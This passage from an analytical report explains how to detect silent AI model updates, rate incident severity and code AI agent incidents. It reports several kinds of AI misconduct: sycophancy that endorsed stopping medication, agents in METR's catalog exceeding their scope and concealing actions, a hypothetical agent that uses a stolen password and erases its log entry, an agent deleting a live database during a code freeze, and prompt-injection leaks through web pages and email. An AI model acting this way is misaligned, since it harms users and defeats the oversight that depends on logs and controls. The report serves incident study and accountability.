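Suppose two May answers to a prompt match at 20 positions on average, and so do two July answers, but a May answer and a July answer match at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be close to 20 and the distance close to 0. To see whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance. If only 1 percent of the random splits give a distance of 12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

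In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models in known ways, for example by storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent, so a negative result is weak evidence that nothing changed. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. For a closed model, outsiders have no released weights to compare with, so they can test for a change only if somebody saved answers from before it.

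More recent methods are cheaper or more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. This method could detect one step of fine-tuning by requesting a single token at a time, but many APIs do not return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the tokens. It looks for "border inputs", where two next tokens are almost equally likely and a slight change to the model can change which one it returns. The paper reports a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods.

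Because the test is sensitive, a positive result can come from an update that has nothing to do with the defect a coder is studying. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. To find out whether flattery has changed, a tester still has to classify the answers as flattering or not and compare the rates.

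A negative result also applies only to the prompts sampled. For this reason, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to resellers that claim to provide well-known models, warns that a pass does not prove that the reseller is serving the real one. General API monitoring would probably have missed both cases above. OpenAI's routing took place in ChatGPT. Fable 5's limits applied only to a narrow set of requests and were present from the first day, so there were no earlier answers to compare.

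### Prompts, release notes and court records

A published system prompt can show when a developer added or removed an instruction, and why a defect disappears from one product but remains in another. The Fable 5 system card reports that the underlying model had become worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on Claude's website largely dealt with this. But a published prompt doesn't reveal routing, retraining, or changes that a developer makes to individual requests. Anthropic listed changes to individual requests as one of the methods for its hidden limits. A leaked prompt is weaker evidence than a published one because people often obtain it by asking the model, which may omit or invent lines. Several matching copies from separate conversations are more convincing than one.

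Release notes give dates and sometimes reasons. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing an o4-mini update less than a week old because its monitoring had detected more "content flags", but it did not describe the content. Other entries are vaguer. In August 2024 OpenAI said users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but that the company was still working out how to describe such differences in detail. The entry for the April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, mentions "subtle changes" to how the model responds. OpenAI later admitted it had not proactively announced that update.

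Developers can also disclose a change late. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 and accidentally reduced a third, called Extended. The entry that discloses this is dated February 4, 25 days later, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. A coder who searched in January might have found complaints but no explanation. Coders who record "no acknowledgement" should therefore always include the date of their last search.

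Court records could settle questions that the other sources can't, because a court can order a company to produce internal messages and test results, which may show what the developer knew and why it made a change. However, court records usually become available long after the event, and the public may see only selected or redacted passages. Coders should distinguish a claim in a complaint, which is one side's allegation, from a document or sworn testimony that supports it.

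### Ruling out other explanations

Before coders attribute a measured drop to a repaired model, they should consider at least five other explanations.

| Explanation | Why the failures might stop | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Another model answers | Ask which model is active; compare with direct access |
| A/B test | The tester's account moved to another group | Repeat from several unrelated accounts |
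| Serving fault | A temporary malfunction caused the failures | Run the same dated version on another host |
| Altered prompt | The operator changed an instruction | Compare published prompts; test without the operator's prompt |
| Chance | One set of trials was unusually bad or good | Run more trials; allow for the number of behaviors tested |

Routing and prompt changes may themselves be deliberate repairs. Coders then choose between "fixed" and "mitigated" by the rule for repaired layers.

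### Separate fields for acknowledgement and change

What a developer has admitted and what outsiders have measured can point in different directions, so each needs its own field. **Acknowledgement** has four values:

- **Full:** the developer confirms the behavior and the change, and says approximately when the change took place.
- **Partial:** it confirms some of this but leaves out an important part.
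- **None:** coders have found no statement by the date of their last search.
- **Denied:** it says that the behavior did not occur or that it made no relevant change.

**Evidence of change** also has four:

- **Confirmed:** the developer identifies the change, or at least two independent testers measure it and rule out chance and A/B testing.
- **Probable:** one tester measures a difference too large to be due to chance, but other explanations remain.
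- **Reported only:** users describe a change without comparable measurements.
- **None found:** somebody repeated the test and found no clear difference.

Evidence often improves with time. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that customer support blamed a safety-routing test, but the user suspects a bug that the company hasn't noticed. The post alone would justify coding the entry as "reported only", but Turley's statement raises it to "confirmed".

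A third field gives the defect's current status: "fixed", "mitigated", "not fixed" or "unknown". "Not fixed" requires evidence that the behavior continues, while "unknown" means nobody has tested it adequately since the last known failure. If the assistant that failed 12 of 200 trials in May fails 9 of 200 in July, the status is "not fixed". If a tester runs only 20 trials in July and sees no failures, the status is "unknown", because 20 trials could easily produce no failures even if the rate were still 6 percent.

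| Case | Acknowledgement | Evidence of change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT routing (candidate) | Partial; no start date | Confirmed | Still in use on October 3, 2025 |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | Full | Confirmed | Fixed by June 12, 2026, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.2's reduced Extended setting | Full, but 25 days late | Confirmed | Fixed February 4, 2026, according to OpenAI |
| Invented assistant, 12 failures and then 2 | None | Probable | Mitigated |

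If the invented assistant had failed zero times in July instead of twice, coders could have entered "fixed" for its problem and labeled the change an unacknowledged fix, as long as they also reported the 1.5 percent bound.

### Should a silent fix add to the count?

A strong reason to count unacknowledged fixes is that a company could otherwise lower its total by saying nothing. Companies that publish detailed accounts of their mistakes would look worst, even though disclosure does not change the behavior users encountered.

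Developers update their models for many reasons, including speed, cost and tone, so coders risk error if they treat every detected change as an admission of a serious defect. If a developer made 50 updates in a year and three of them repaired a serious defect, a coder who inferred such a defect from each update would be wrong 47 times.

Coders can avoid both problems by using evidence from before the change to decide whether a defect enters the count, and evidence of the change only to decide the defect's status. The assistant's 12 failures in May are enough to establish repeatability, so the defect counts if it passes the other tests. The July result does not alter the count. If the only evidence is that an API's outputs changed, coders should keep the change as a lead.

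The remaining cases are defects that users complained about but nobody measured before they disappeared. Coders can still count such a defect if two unrelated users saved logs from the same version, as the rule for public posts requires. Sometimes testers can also go back to the old version. For example, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through the API when it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

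Software companies sometimes release security fixes without announcing them, and researchers call these fixes silent patches. The argument for silence is that an announcement would direct attackers to the flaw while many customers still have the old program. But attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new files, and customers who have heard nothing may see no reason to update. Under the CVE rules, a silently patched flaw can still be eligible for an identifier.

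When a model runs on the developer's servers, outsiders have no files to compare and customers have no update to install. Customers still need an announcement so they know which earlier answers to check again. If a shop owner signed a ruinous contract in May on the assistant's advice, an unannounced repair in July doesn't help her, but with a notice she might see a lawyer while she can still cancel.

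## Severity scales applied to the same cases

Under the starting rule, a defect is serious if it has a plausible consequence beyond annoyance. The rule doesn't rank serious defects, so a chatbot that praises Hitler and one that wastes a week of an engineer's time get the same label. Several existing scales could rank them, but the scales measure different things, so a case can rank high on one and at the bottom of another.

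### Thresholds, harm levels and conduct tiers

The legal definitions set thresholds, based mostly on death, serious injury, major disruption or catastrophic risk. They can't be used to rank events that fall below those thresholds, which include most of the cases so far.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and gives each incident a level from 1 to 5 for every type of harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the original ten types, which he based on a classification by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now lists 13, with psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse as additions. MIT FutureTech, a research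 group, gave experts these criteria for the original ten in a survey about AI risks:

| Type of harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | None or minor injuries | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths |
| Infrastructure | None or brief local disruption | Moderate to significant local disruption | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
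| Property damage | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1–100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Direct financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1–100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Environment | None or minor, reversible | At least partly reversible | Long-term or ecosystem-level | Ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage | Continental or global devastation |
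| Toxic or malicious content | None to moderately offensive | Highly offensive content to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Targeted harassment to incitement to violence affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalization | Breakdown of society or of trust worldwide |
| Differential treatment | None to noticeable bias | Clear to systemic discrimination | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systemic oppression | Systemic oppression worldwide |
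| Human and civil rights | None to limited restrictions | Severe restrictions affecting thousands | Widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Abolition of rights |
| Democratic norms | None to minor violations | Election interference | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse |
| Privacy | None or contained breach of basic data | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people | Total surveillance |

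A level does not mean the same thing in every row, and Mylius says that it is not meant to. Election interference is "minor" on this scale, while a single death is "substantial". The steps are also uneven. Moving up one level usually multiplies a financial loss by a hundred, and a loss of $50 billion has no level. Adding or averaging levels would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

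METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades the conduct of AI agents in 44 cases where an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, collected the cases for its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026, and Appendix D of that report contains the full rubric. Each case gets one grade for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and another for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

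The overreach and deception grades each have four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. At the low end, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier, judging overreach by how hard it would be for a human to achieve the same thing and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably.

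The catalog shows what agents can do but not how often they do it. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mostly reflect how much it publishes.

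### Three cases on each scale

The table applies each scale to the GPT-4o update, Grok's posts of July 2025 and the three Claude server faults of 2025. It treats the laws as if they had been in force at the time. The entries are judgments based on the public record and may differ from the MIT tracker's ratings. "Unsettled" marks questions that can't be decided from the evidence.

| Scale | GPT-4o update | Grok, July 2025 | Claude faults, 2025 |
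|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Unsettled; no finding of serious harm to health | Unsettled; depends on whether the posts infringed fundamental-rights obligations | No known qualifying harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No |
| MIT, physical harm | 1; unsettled | 1 | 1 |
| MIT, toxic or malicious content | 1 or 2; unsettled | 2 or 3; unsettled | 1 |
| MIT, financial loss | 1; nobody has measured it | 1 | 1 for a typical user; total unsettled |
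| METR, overreach | None recorded | None recorded | Not applicable |
| METR, deception | None recorded | None recorded | Not applicable |

No public finding links an injury to the few days the GPT-4o update was live. If a court traced one death to the update, the physical harm rating would rise from 1 to 3. The content rating depends on how many people received advice as bad as the endorsement of stopping medication, and OpenAI has not published that number.

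Grok's posts were certainly highly offensive, which makes them at least a 2. They also attacked named people, which suggests a 3, but the criterion for level 3 mentions harm "affecting thousands". If that phrase applies to targeted harassment, the posts probably meet it when everyone who read them counts as affected, but probably not when only the targets count. Two careful coders could therefore agree on the facts and still score Grok differently.

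None of the three cases would belong in METR's catalog. Flattery isn't a deliberate step against the user's intention in the way that breaking into a file is. Grok was following its instructions, and the Claude faults involved no choice by the model.

### When harm and conduct point in different directions

The GPT-4o update could rank high on harm but would still rank low on conduct. The same can be true of an agent that makes an honest mistake. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old customer records", and the agent misunderstands which records are old. It deletes the whole database, which costs the company $2 million, and immediately reports the deletion. The financial loss is level 3 on the harm scale, but the agent neither knowingly exceeded its task nor hid anything.

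Now suppose an agent lacks permission to open a file it needs for a sales report. It finds a manager's password in another file, uses it, and deletes the record of doing so from its log. The report is accurate and nobody loses anything, so the harm is level 1. On METR's scale this agent would rank well above the first one, because it got past a routine security control and hid what it had done.

The catalog's 18 cases from METR's evaluations involved test tasks, so cheating on them did not harm any customers. Twenty-five of the 44 cases combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

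A conduct scale is useful because it can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", because coders have to infer what a model knew. Even Anthropic had to revise its account of what its models believed during their break-ins. Coders should base the grade on visible evidence, such as an explicit prohibition in the instructions or an altered log.

### Two reviewers and ten incidents

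Trained people often disagree even when they rate only harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, using only the raw reports. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. The EU risk level classifies an AI system under the AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and does not measure how much harm an event caused.

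A kappa of 0.31 is low, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers disagreed about most ratings. Few incidents cause all ten types of harm, so many ratings are likely to be 1, and kappa can then be low despite frequent agreement. For example, suppose two reviewers make 100 ratings and use only levels 1 and 2. Both choose 1 in 87 cases and both choose 2 in three. In the other ten they disagree, with each choosing the higher level five times. They match in 90 percent of cases, but the agreement expected by chance is already 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.853, so

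κ = (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.32

The remaining agreement still matters, because anyone ranking incidents cares about the few ratings above 1. In this example, the reviewers agreed on only three of the 13 ratings that either of them placed at level 2.

The pilot was too small to give a reliable estimate. With ten incidents, changing one EU rating moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points, and kappa can move further. The harm figure uses 100 ratings, but they come in groups of ten, each from one incident and reviewer, so they provide less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents. With only two reviewers, one person's unusual reading of the scale could explain much of the disagreement. MIT also chose the incidents to cover seven risk domains, so they don't match the mix in the database. The pilot is a reason to distrust small differences between severity scores,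 but it can't show how reliable the scale would be with more reviewers or better instructions.

The same caution applies to the finding that several language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human baseline for harm severity. The baseline was low and, as in the study of scheming posts, the models were compared with a consensus, which is easier to match than a single rater. From spot checks of an earlier version of the tracker, Mylius estimated that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. On this scale, two levels can separate a severe injury from mass casualties.

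Coders may agree more when severity is broken into simpler questions. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.56 when they judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, and 0.68 for a question about chatbots. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which codes 1,331 incidents involving children, reports a kappa of 0.58 for yes-or-no flags of worst-case harm. These figures give some support for simpler questions, but they are hard to compare with MIT's because the incidents and versions of kappa differ.

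### Harm spread over many users

The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the tracker therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. Suppose the Claude faults made 30,000 programmers each lose an hour of work worth $50. Each loss is level 1, but together they come to $1.5 million, which is level 3. The rating depends on whether coders count the case as 30,000 events or one.

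In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules for passing incidents to higher authorities would catch the incidents that matter. They wrote eight criteria, including AI causation, shared root causes, severity and spread across borders, and applied them to ten documented incidents. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

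The severity scales worked less well for psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. For any single conversation, nobody can say whether the person would have come to harm without the AI, and each exchange may look too minor to report. Gomez and colleagues call such harms standing conditions, meaning ongoing harms across large populations with no clear beginning or end. Rules written for single events don't fit them, because a rule triggered by the presence of harm would always apply, and one triggered by a distinct event would never apply.

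The paper's partial solution is to group incidents with the same root cause and rate them together, as the EU already requires of banks and other financial firms when their computer systems fail. Grouping helped with psychological harm, but the severity scale remained a problem. The paper reports that this case met the severity criterion, which requires level 4, but also that it reached no higher than level 3 in any single category. The scale had no way to combine several ratings of 3 into a higher one, so the result seems to have depended more on the assessors' overall judgment than on the scale's wording.

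For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal change, as banks do with losses from fraud. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of a mental health crisis in a normal week, and the agreed limit is 80. If an update raises the rate to 90, the developer would have to report it. In a service with 500 million users, the rise from 70 to 90 would mean 100,000 more people showing these signs each week.

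This approach also helps establish cause. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but that figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. The people who use a service change little from one week to the next, so a sudden rise after an update is better evidence that the update caused harm. However, the approach would miss a product whose rate was harmful from its first day, because it would show no rise. This monitoring might have caught the GPT-4o update, but it would not reveal whether the version OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic. Coders should therefore also compare the rate with that of other models.

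### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The strongest claims about harm from GPT-4o are in lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied the allegations and said that Raine's misuse or unintended use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, to the extent the death had any cause.

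More suits followed, and at the end of January 2026 a judge ordered the California cases coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The cases include claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raine family and is not a neutral source, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o.

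MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the coordinated cases had reached the selection of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs by early August 2026. In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, filed another suit, alleging that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from seizure medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* calls the allegations unproven and contested.

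Eight US states also sued OpenAI on October 14 over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable people. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) covered the state suits and dozens of private ones the next day, when no court had established the allegations. The number of suits is weak evidence that the allegations are true. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages, so coders shouldn't treat the complaints as eight independent confirmations.

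Coders also have to match each alleged harm to a configuration. Wan died in February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering April update. Even if a court accepted every claim in her parents' suit, the finding would concern a later version of GPT-4o. It belongs in the record for the April update only if evidence shows that the same tendency persisted after the rollback, and otherwise needs its own record.

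### Revising a rating without rewriting the past

Severity ratings should be revised when new evidence appears. The first reports of a problem rarely contain much information about its consequences, and a rating fixed in the first week would not reflect a later court finding or medical study. But frequent revision makes older models look worse than newer ones, because victims, journalists and courts have had more time to investigate them. Lawsuits also tend to involve popular products and companies that can afford to pay damages.

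When a case's severity rating changes, coders can add a new dated rating and keep the old one. They should use the latest rating to describe what is now known about a case, but compare models using the ratings in place at a fixed time after each problem became public, such as twelve months.

Each rating of actual harm also needs one of three evidence labels:

- **Alleged:** a complaint, user or news report claims the harm.
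- **Supported:** documents, sworn testimony or independent research support the claim that the model contributed.
- **Established:** a court has found that it contributed, or the developer has admitted it.

A settlement doesn't change the label by itself, because companies often settle without admitting anything. A dismissal may also rest on a legal point unrelated to whether the harm occurred. The Raine and Wan claims are "alleged" on the public record described here, though court-authenticated chat logs could raise them to "supported".

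The lawsuits may change the rating for harm that happened, but they matter less for the rating of possible harm. In April 2025, months before any family sued, users reported that the updated GPT-4o had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. A coder could see then that someone might die by following such advice, so the rating for possible harm was already high.

### Four codes instead of one score

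Some existing scales combine actual and possible harm. In an older classification in the AI Incident Database, "critical" harm includes events in which many people died and events in which many almost died, so the label doesn't show whether anybody was hurt. CSET's framework separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of MIT's data with separate columns for direct, indirect and inferred severity, so an analyst who takes the highest value may be using an inference instead of a recorded loss.

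A codebook for behavioral defects should have four separate codes.

Coders record **realized harm** as the highest MIT level the evidence supports, along with the type of harm and an evidence label. They enter 0 if nobody has reported any harm, because MIT's level 1 covers both minor harm and no harm. They rate all the harm from one defect together, so many small losses can add up, and enter "unknown" if nobody has measured the total.

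**Potential harm** is the worst plausible consequence for someone who relies on the behavior or becomes its target:

| Level | Worst plausible consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance or a short delay |
| 1 | A loss from which the person can recover, such as a wasted week of work |
| 2 | Lasting damage to health, finances, reputation or legal rights |
| 3 | Death |
| 4 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

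Coders can imagine a way for almost any error to end in a death, so they should cite a recorded output and describe in one sentence how it could lead to the consequence. They should also consider the people the product is likely to reach. Gomez and colleagues point out that reinforcing a delusion is more dangerous for a user who already has psychosis, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people.

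**Exposure** is how many people, or what share, could have encountered the behavior, and for how long. Coders should enter figures instead of a level, because the figures are often missing and a level would hide that.

**Conduct** uses METR's two grades for agents that act through tools. It stays at "not applicable" for service faults.

| Code | GPT-4o update | Grok, July 2025 | Claude faults, 2025 |
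|---|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | None established | 2 or 3, content; supported | Level unknown; total loss unmeasured |
| Potential harm | 3 | 2; arguably 3 | 1 |
| Exposure | Up to 500 million weekly users; less than a week | Readers of X, number unknown; 16 hours | About 30% of Claude Code users met the misrouting fault; six weeks |
| Conduct | None recorded | None recorded | Not applicable |

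Grok's rating for potential harm depends on its violent posts about Will Stancil. A reader might have acted on them, but coders could reasonably disagree about how plausible that was. The Claude faults aren't counted as behavioral defects, but they keep their ratings so that readers of the separate list of service faults can see which ones mattered.

### Where "serious" should begin

A defect should count as serious if its potential harm is level 1 or higher. This keeps the starting rule but gives coders a firmer test than "beyond annoyance", because they have to name a loss. Realized harm and exposure should not affect this threshold, since both depend heavily on how many people use the product.

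A defect should count as serious based on conduct alone if an agent in ordinary use gets past a security control against its instructions or conceals what it did. Even when the outcome is harmless, the user depends on security controls and logs to notice the next problem, which may cause harm. The agent that used the manager's password would qualify if it did so repeatedly.

A threshold at level 0 would include the formatting marks that GPT-4 put around its code in June 2023, as well as Claude Code's lower effort setting and brevity instruction. The total would depend largely on how much users complain about small irritations. A threshold at level 2 would exclude Fable 5's hidden limits, whose clearest likely harm is wasted work, and probably Grok's May remarks about South Africa. The GPT-4o update and Grok's July posts would still count.

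With the threshold at level 3, the GPT-4o update would still count, but whether Grok's July posts counted would depend on how a coder judged the risk of violence. This threshold would suit a regulator with time to investigate only the gravest cases. It would work poorly for comparing developers, because so few cases would remain that one disputed judgment could reverse their ranking. Anyone who publishes a total should give it at levels 1, 2 and 3, along with the weighted kappa for potential harm, so that readers can see how much the total depends on the threshold and how consistently coders rated the cases.

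## The Agent Incident Registry: from reports to coded records

Coding several hundred reports is harder than coding a few well-known cases, because rules that seem clear in one case must also work consistently in the others. The Agent Incident Registry, a public collection of events involving AI agents, shows how coders can do this step by step. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe the collection's 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 5, 2026. They acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. The paper's accompanying files include the coding rules and every decision to merge reports, so outsiders can check much of the work.

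### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They gather leads by source and never by type of attack, according to the website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026). This is sensible because a search for one kind of attack would mostly find what the searchers already expected.

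The search produced 602 candidates. Many described the same event, so Kumar and colleagues looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

Every record needs at least one retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. Kumar and colleagues exclude from all statistics another 52 leads that had no retrievable support. If the original source is unavailable, a secondary report is enough for a "medium-confidence" record, and 30 records have this label.

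This rule prevents coders from relying on memory, but a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. A news story about an unverified screenshot could supply the required quotation, so a defect would still have to meet the stricter evidence rules for public posts.

The registry also excludes deepfakes and disputes about training data. Enkrypt AI describes it as "not a list of things models said", and it leaves out generic jailbreaks that produce only text unless a concrete security or safety control failed.

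The trigger rule for defects would also exclude that jailbreak, but the two rules can lead to different classifications when an attack has consequences. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent leak a file, the event belongs in the registry, but a count of defects may include it only as a safeguard failure. The GPT-4o update's flattery, by contrast, is a defect but would probably not qualify for the registry, because it involved no tools or delegated authority.

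The registry's 92 "safety failures" are the best starting point for finding defects, because no adversary triggered them. They include cases where agents ran destructive commands or published something without being told to.

### Merging, splitting and naming records

A record can represent an event, a campaign of attacks, a coordinated security advisory or a single vulnerability. Several reports of one event count as one record, as does a campaign that uses many malicious files. When researchers disclose a vulnerability that criminals later exploit, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about realized harm.

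*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which combines three incident databases, adds a useful rule for long-running cases. It counts a harmful event or continuing episode once and treats later lawsuits and investigations as part of it. A death and the resulting lawsuit are therefore one incident, even if the suit attracts new coverage a year later.

These rules count events, so anyone coding defects needs to adapt them. If an agent tends to obey text on web pages, a researcher's disclosure of that tendency and a later theft that exploits it could produce two registry records for one defect. The records also differ greatly in scale, since a campaign with thousands of victims and one programmer's lost database each count once.

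Each record has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the deletion of a live database by Replit's agent. Kumar and colleagues never reuse an identifier. When they merge two records, the old identifier becomes an alias, so citations that use it still lead to the right record. They correct records in place and note where the correction came from.

Defect records need permanent identifiers even more, because coders may later split a defect in two or reopen it when it recurs. If they renumbered the list each time, readers could not tell whether a new total came from new evidence or from regrouping the old evidence.

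### How an event came to light and whether it did harm

Two events from the summer of 2025 show why the registry records these facts separately. In June, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues code this as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer, although the paper they cite calls it a "real-world" exploit. In July, the Replit agent reportedly deleted the database during a freeze on changes, which they code as realized harm, meaning a real party suffered a consequence.

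| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an observed attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no adversary supplied the trigger | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Of the 202 field events and safety failures, 179 involved realized harm, compared with 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of records with realized harm, 38 percent, therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the registry contains. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations, agents would be no safer, but the share would fall to 27 percent (184 / 687).

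A single prolific publisher can noticeably change the share of records that involve realized harm. Kumar and colleagues pay particular attention to 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Realized harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24 percent. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving realized harm. Excluding that website's records raises the share to 31 percent.

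The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Among the 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8 percent of those about assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous systems. Most of this difference seems to come from how the events came to light rather than from autonomy. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, realized harm occurred in 6 of 7 about assistants and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous systems, though seven records are too few for a firm comparison.

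Five disclosures and demonstrations were harmful, so harm needs its own field instead of being inferred from the type of report. In one research demonstration, code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented. A codebook for defects should likewise record whether users, the developer, outside researchers or a court revealed a defect, and should not infer harm from who revealed it.

### Missing facts and disputed agency

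For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held. Kumar and colleagues enter "unknown" in such cases, because a news report's failure to mention a safeguard isn't evidence that the agent had none. They also leave the safeguard field out of their quantitative analysis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* attributes such gaps partly to incident reporting's reliance on largely public data, which excludes potentially sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history.

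*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, handled missing information differently. When the coders couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the decision as wrong even though the facts were unclear. This approach can help in studying risks, but it mixes harms that happened with harms the coders assumed. Separate codes for potential and realized harm avoid this.

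Coders may also disagree about who acted. The registry has four causal roles: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or somebody only elicited a response. Kumar and colleagues chose one role for each record and flagged 113 choices as debatable. They then calculated how much those choices could matter.

Of the 380 records coded as cases in which the agent acted, 124 (33 percent) involved realized harm. Sixty-five of the 380 were disputed, 24 with realized harm and 41 without. Removing only the 24 lowers the share to 28 percent (100 / 356), and removing only the 41 raises it to 37 percent (124 / 339). Disputed records coded under other roles could also move into the group, so the share could range from 27 to 42 percent depending on how all the disputed records are assigned.

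These bounds are more informative than a note that some labels are uncertain. But they cover only disagreements that somebody flagged, so they may miss errors that nobody noticed. They also don't account for events that never became public.

### Measuring agreement between coders

One curator made or settled the registry's initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This kind of review can catch omissions and inconsistencies, but a reviewer may accept a defensible label that they would not have chosen. The review therefore can't show whether two people would have independently chosen the same labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic.

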